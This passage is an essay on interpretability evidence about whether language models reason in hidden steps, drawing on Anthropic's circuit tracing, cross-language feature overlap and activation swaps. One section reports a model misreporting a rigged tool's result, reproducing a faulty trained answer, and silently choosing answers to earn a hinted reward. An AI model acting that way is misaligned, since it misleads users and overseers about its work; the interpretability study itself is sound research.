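A sceptic could respond that Haiku is small too, and raise the same objection to it as to toy networks. It was one of Anthropic's smaller models even when the tracing papers came out, and by December 2026 it is several generations old. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

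The small-model objection works only if there is some reason for the algorithms to disappear as models grow. Mitchell's worry about huge collections of narrow rules provides one. If she is right, larger models should rely more on special cases.

Addition is an exception. Ameisen and colleagues found that their 18-layer research model adds two-digit numbers with the same structure as Haiku, so the larger model had not replaced the procedure with stored sums. Because both are general language models, the comparison tests the effect of size but not of narrow training. The evidence on narrow training is a looser resemblance. The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J and Llama look much like the angles in the tiny network trained on modular addition, so at least one toy result carried over in outline.

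### One circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how much each model shares between languages. They first asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had nearly the same shape. Features for smallness and for opposites, which respond in many languages, led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language and selected the right word.

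Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three pruned graphs, so the circuits are similar but not identical.

The researchers then replaced one part of the circuit at a time:

- Operation: they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
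- Word: they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from English. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- Language: they replaced the features that detect the language. Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

The synonym swap needed six times the features' normal activation, though it began to work at about four times in all three languages. The graphs also have a gap in the middle, because the features for opposites seem to act by changing what the model attends to, and attribution graphs of this kind don't trace that.

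To find out whether such sharing is common, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they listed every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph, then compared the lists for two languages:

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one version

Suppose 60 features are active in the English version, 50 are active in the French one, and 30 are active in both. Then 80 features are active in at least one version, and the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only overlap above that baseline suggests that the model represents the shared meaning in the same way.

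In the first and last layers, most features were each specific to one language, which makes sense for layers that process and output particular words. The middle layers shared more features across languages. Haiku shared more than a smaller model did, and the gap was especially clear for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. Those pairs don't share a script, so similar spelling can't explain the gap.

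Mitchell's worry would lead us to expect nearly the opposite of this. Haiku presumably had more room for separate English and Chinese features, yet it shared more features between the two languages. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and each model needs its own transcoder, which might account for some of the difference. The overlap also shows only that the shared features are active, and the evidence that Haiku uses them comes from the swaps.

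Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku in a sense translates concepts into a "universal mental language", but they add that English is something like the default, because the shared features for largeness connect more strongly to English words than to words in other languages. A later experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also suggests this. When Claude read a Chinese question about the opposite of 小 ("small"), the English words "big" and "bigger" were readable in its middle layers. After researchers replaced them with "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

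### Tracing in newer Claude models

Anthropic has traced hidden steps in several newer deployed models, mostly with tools other than attribution graphs. The most systematic of this work is the two-hop swaps in the Claude 4.5 models.

Those swaps used directions tied to single words, so the results might have been an artifact of the method. The researchers built a second representation of each intermediate step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this representation into the part that word directions could rebuild, usually 10% to 15% of the variation, and the remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the smaller part produced the intended answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The intermediate step seems to be real, and most of its effect comes from a small part of the activity.

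They also tried a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". Claude completed it with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, the line ended with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". This usefully extends the rabbit result to a different poem, although only one word before the rhyme changed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how researchers used attribution graphs to investigate the model's odd behaviour. In one test, they gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers wondered whether the model was lying.

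The graph suggested that the model had reported an answer it had already formed while processing the question, instead of the tool's result. Attention to the tool's result promoted a number ending in 92, while attention to the question promoted the one ending in 91 that the model reported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached the same account by reading descriptions of the model's activations. These descriptions referred to deception only after the model had given the wrong report, so it apparently detected the mismatch afterwards and had not planned to mislead anyone.

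In the other case, which comes from training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, then wrote 48, at one point writing that a demon had possessed it. Training had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the answer to this problem. In the graph, the 48 traced back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the question.

These two graphs are harder to tell apart than Anthropic's descriptions suggest. In both, the model has a feature for its answer while it is still reading the question, but Anthropic calls the 491 computed and the 48 memorized. That distinction is probably right, since 48 is wrong and matches a faulty training label. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the model got 491. Changing the numbers in the question would be an easy test, because a computed answer should change with them. Anthropic describes no intervention on either graph, so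 both are weaker evidence than the Texas swaps.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene in another case. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of its activations and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. The edit didn't name a number, so it seems to have changed an unstated belief that the model used to choose its answer. The researchers note that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

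Anthropic did all of these studies on its own models. They make it hard to argue that hidden steps disappear in models larger than Haiku, but researchers outside the company can't repeat them on the same models.

### How often models use hidden steps

Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate steps internally. But they also warn that the published cases are a biased sample, so those cases don't give much support for "routinely".

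Fixed sets of questions are better for this purpose. Researchers have used them to test Gemma, the newer Claude models and, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro. But all these questions were written to require several steps, so the results measure roughly how often a model manages the steps when a question requires them. They provide very little evidence about what the model does for ordinary users.

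Whether a model relies on an internal representation also depends on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Claude represented the word "Spanish" in both tasks but relied on that representation only to name the author. The researchers report that recalling a single fact doesn't depend on these word-like representations either.

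It would be tempting to conclude that the model reasons in the first case and retrieves in the second. The line-breaking task shows why this would be a mistake. Researchers replaced Claude's representations of numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties:

| Task | Original result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Say how long a line is | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
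| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | Breaks in about the right place | No change |

Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines by counting characters, but the word-based method can't detect that calculation, so on this test alone line breaking might be mistaken for a memorized habit. Any estimate of how often models compute in hidden steps will therefore depend on the tool, and is likely to be too low if researchers treat everything the tool misses as retrieval.

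To settle how often models reason in hidden steps, researchers would have to draw prompts at random from ordinary use, decide in advance what counts as a hidden step, and publish the failures along with the successes. None of these studies does that. Models might still use such steps only rarely, though that claim looks much weaker for questions that clearly need them.

### Retrieval in smaller pieces

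Someone could accept all the experiments and still call the results retrieval, because each step recalls a stored fact and the method for combining the facts may be stored too.

Defenders answer that combining the parts is the computation. The language experiments use two operations (opposite and synonym), two words (small and hot) and three languages, which allow twelve possible questions. A model that stores whole answers needs twelve entries. A model that combines parts needs representations of only seven things and a way to connect them, and each new language adds one part instead of four answers. The researchers didn't test all twelve combinations, but they showed that each kind of part can change while the others stay the same.

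The triangle case is an example of a deployed model retrieving a whole answer. Opus 4.6 had stored the answer 48, and its own correct working could not override it. If Haiku had stored "Austin" in the same way, the Texas swaps should have failed.

I think the defenders are right about these cases, because combining two or three recalled facts is a kind of computation. I also think the sceptics are right to resist the larger conclusion people draw from them, since these cases don't show that the model can combine ten facts or that it will combine unfamiliar ones.

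### The sceptics' arguments and the replies

Kambhampati's recent arguments concern the reasoning that models write out, not the tracing papers. His group presented a position paper at a 2026 machine learning conference urging people to stop treating this text as a record of thought. Quanta Magazine also reports work by Weiyan Shi and others in which removing half of the written reasoning barely affected performance. In a passage from the same article, quoted on the link blog skybrian, Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words barely matter as long as they prompt something useful.

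Good evidence supports this as a claim about written text. For example, the filler numbers that helped Gemini contain nothing about the answer. But the content of the hidden steps matters a great deal, because Haiku's answer changes with the state researchers substitute for Texas. If the written words are often just a prompt to memory, more of the work must happen inside the model, where researchers found the intermediate steps.

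His older argument about the constant time a model spends on each token applies directly to hidden steps. Maar and colleagues reply that people also have limited planning abilities and still plan ahead when they speak, and that a rhyme doesn't need much planning. Their reply answers the argument for couplets but concedes it for harder problems.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues more broadly in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that language models have persistent weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalization. He also defends an Apple paper that criticized reasoning models. One person Quanta interviewed said Apple's results were wrong and blamed a training quirk that he said had disappeared with GPT-5.5. Apple did not make its researchers available to respond.

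The Apple paper is weak evidence about mechanism, whoever is right about it. A model can have a real procedure that is narrow or unreliable, as most people do for long division. Haiku, for example, fails most two-hop questions about numbers but still uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin.

Anthropic's public statements also deserve some scepticism. Its summary for general readers reports that the intermediate steps of a maths problem appear inside Claude in the right order, and compares this to the way some people think in words without saying them aloud. The order of the steps is an experimental result, but the comparison is an analogy, and it fits the line-breaking count badly. *J-Space* (2026), an outside commentary, responded to the work with some weariness because claims to have read a model's mind had already appeared several times. The fairest reply is that, unlike the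 Haiku study, the newer swaps covered many prompts and several models.

### Observations that would count against each side

The defenders' case would be much weaker if researchers took a large set of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly, replaced the intermediate step in each, and found that most answers stayed the same. The researchers would first need to show that the replacement method works on other questions, since a faulty method could also leave the answers unchanged. The case would also be weaker if larger models shared fewer features between languages or used stored sums instead of the addition circuit.

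The Constantinople example is a counterexample to the n-gram version of the retrieval view. Kambhampati's broader version predicts that models will do worse as a problem looks less like their training text, even when its logic is the same. Even o1-preview did much worse on planning puzzles when their terms were renamed, which fits this prediction. Equal scores on the ordinary and renamed puzzles would have counted against it.

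A better test would use made-up facts. Researchers could train a current model on two such facts in separate documents, then ask it a question that requires both and have it answer without writing out its reasoning. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed this test in 2024, which is some of the best evidence for the sceptics' view. If a newer model passed, and replacing the fictional intermediate step changed its answer to match, the model could not have retrieved the combined fact from its training data.

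Chollet could still say that the model had a template for combining two facts. To make that a prediction, he would need to name a combination of steps for which the model has no template. Researchers could then test whether the model fails on it.
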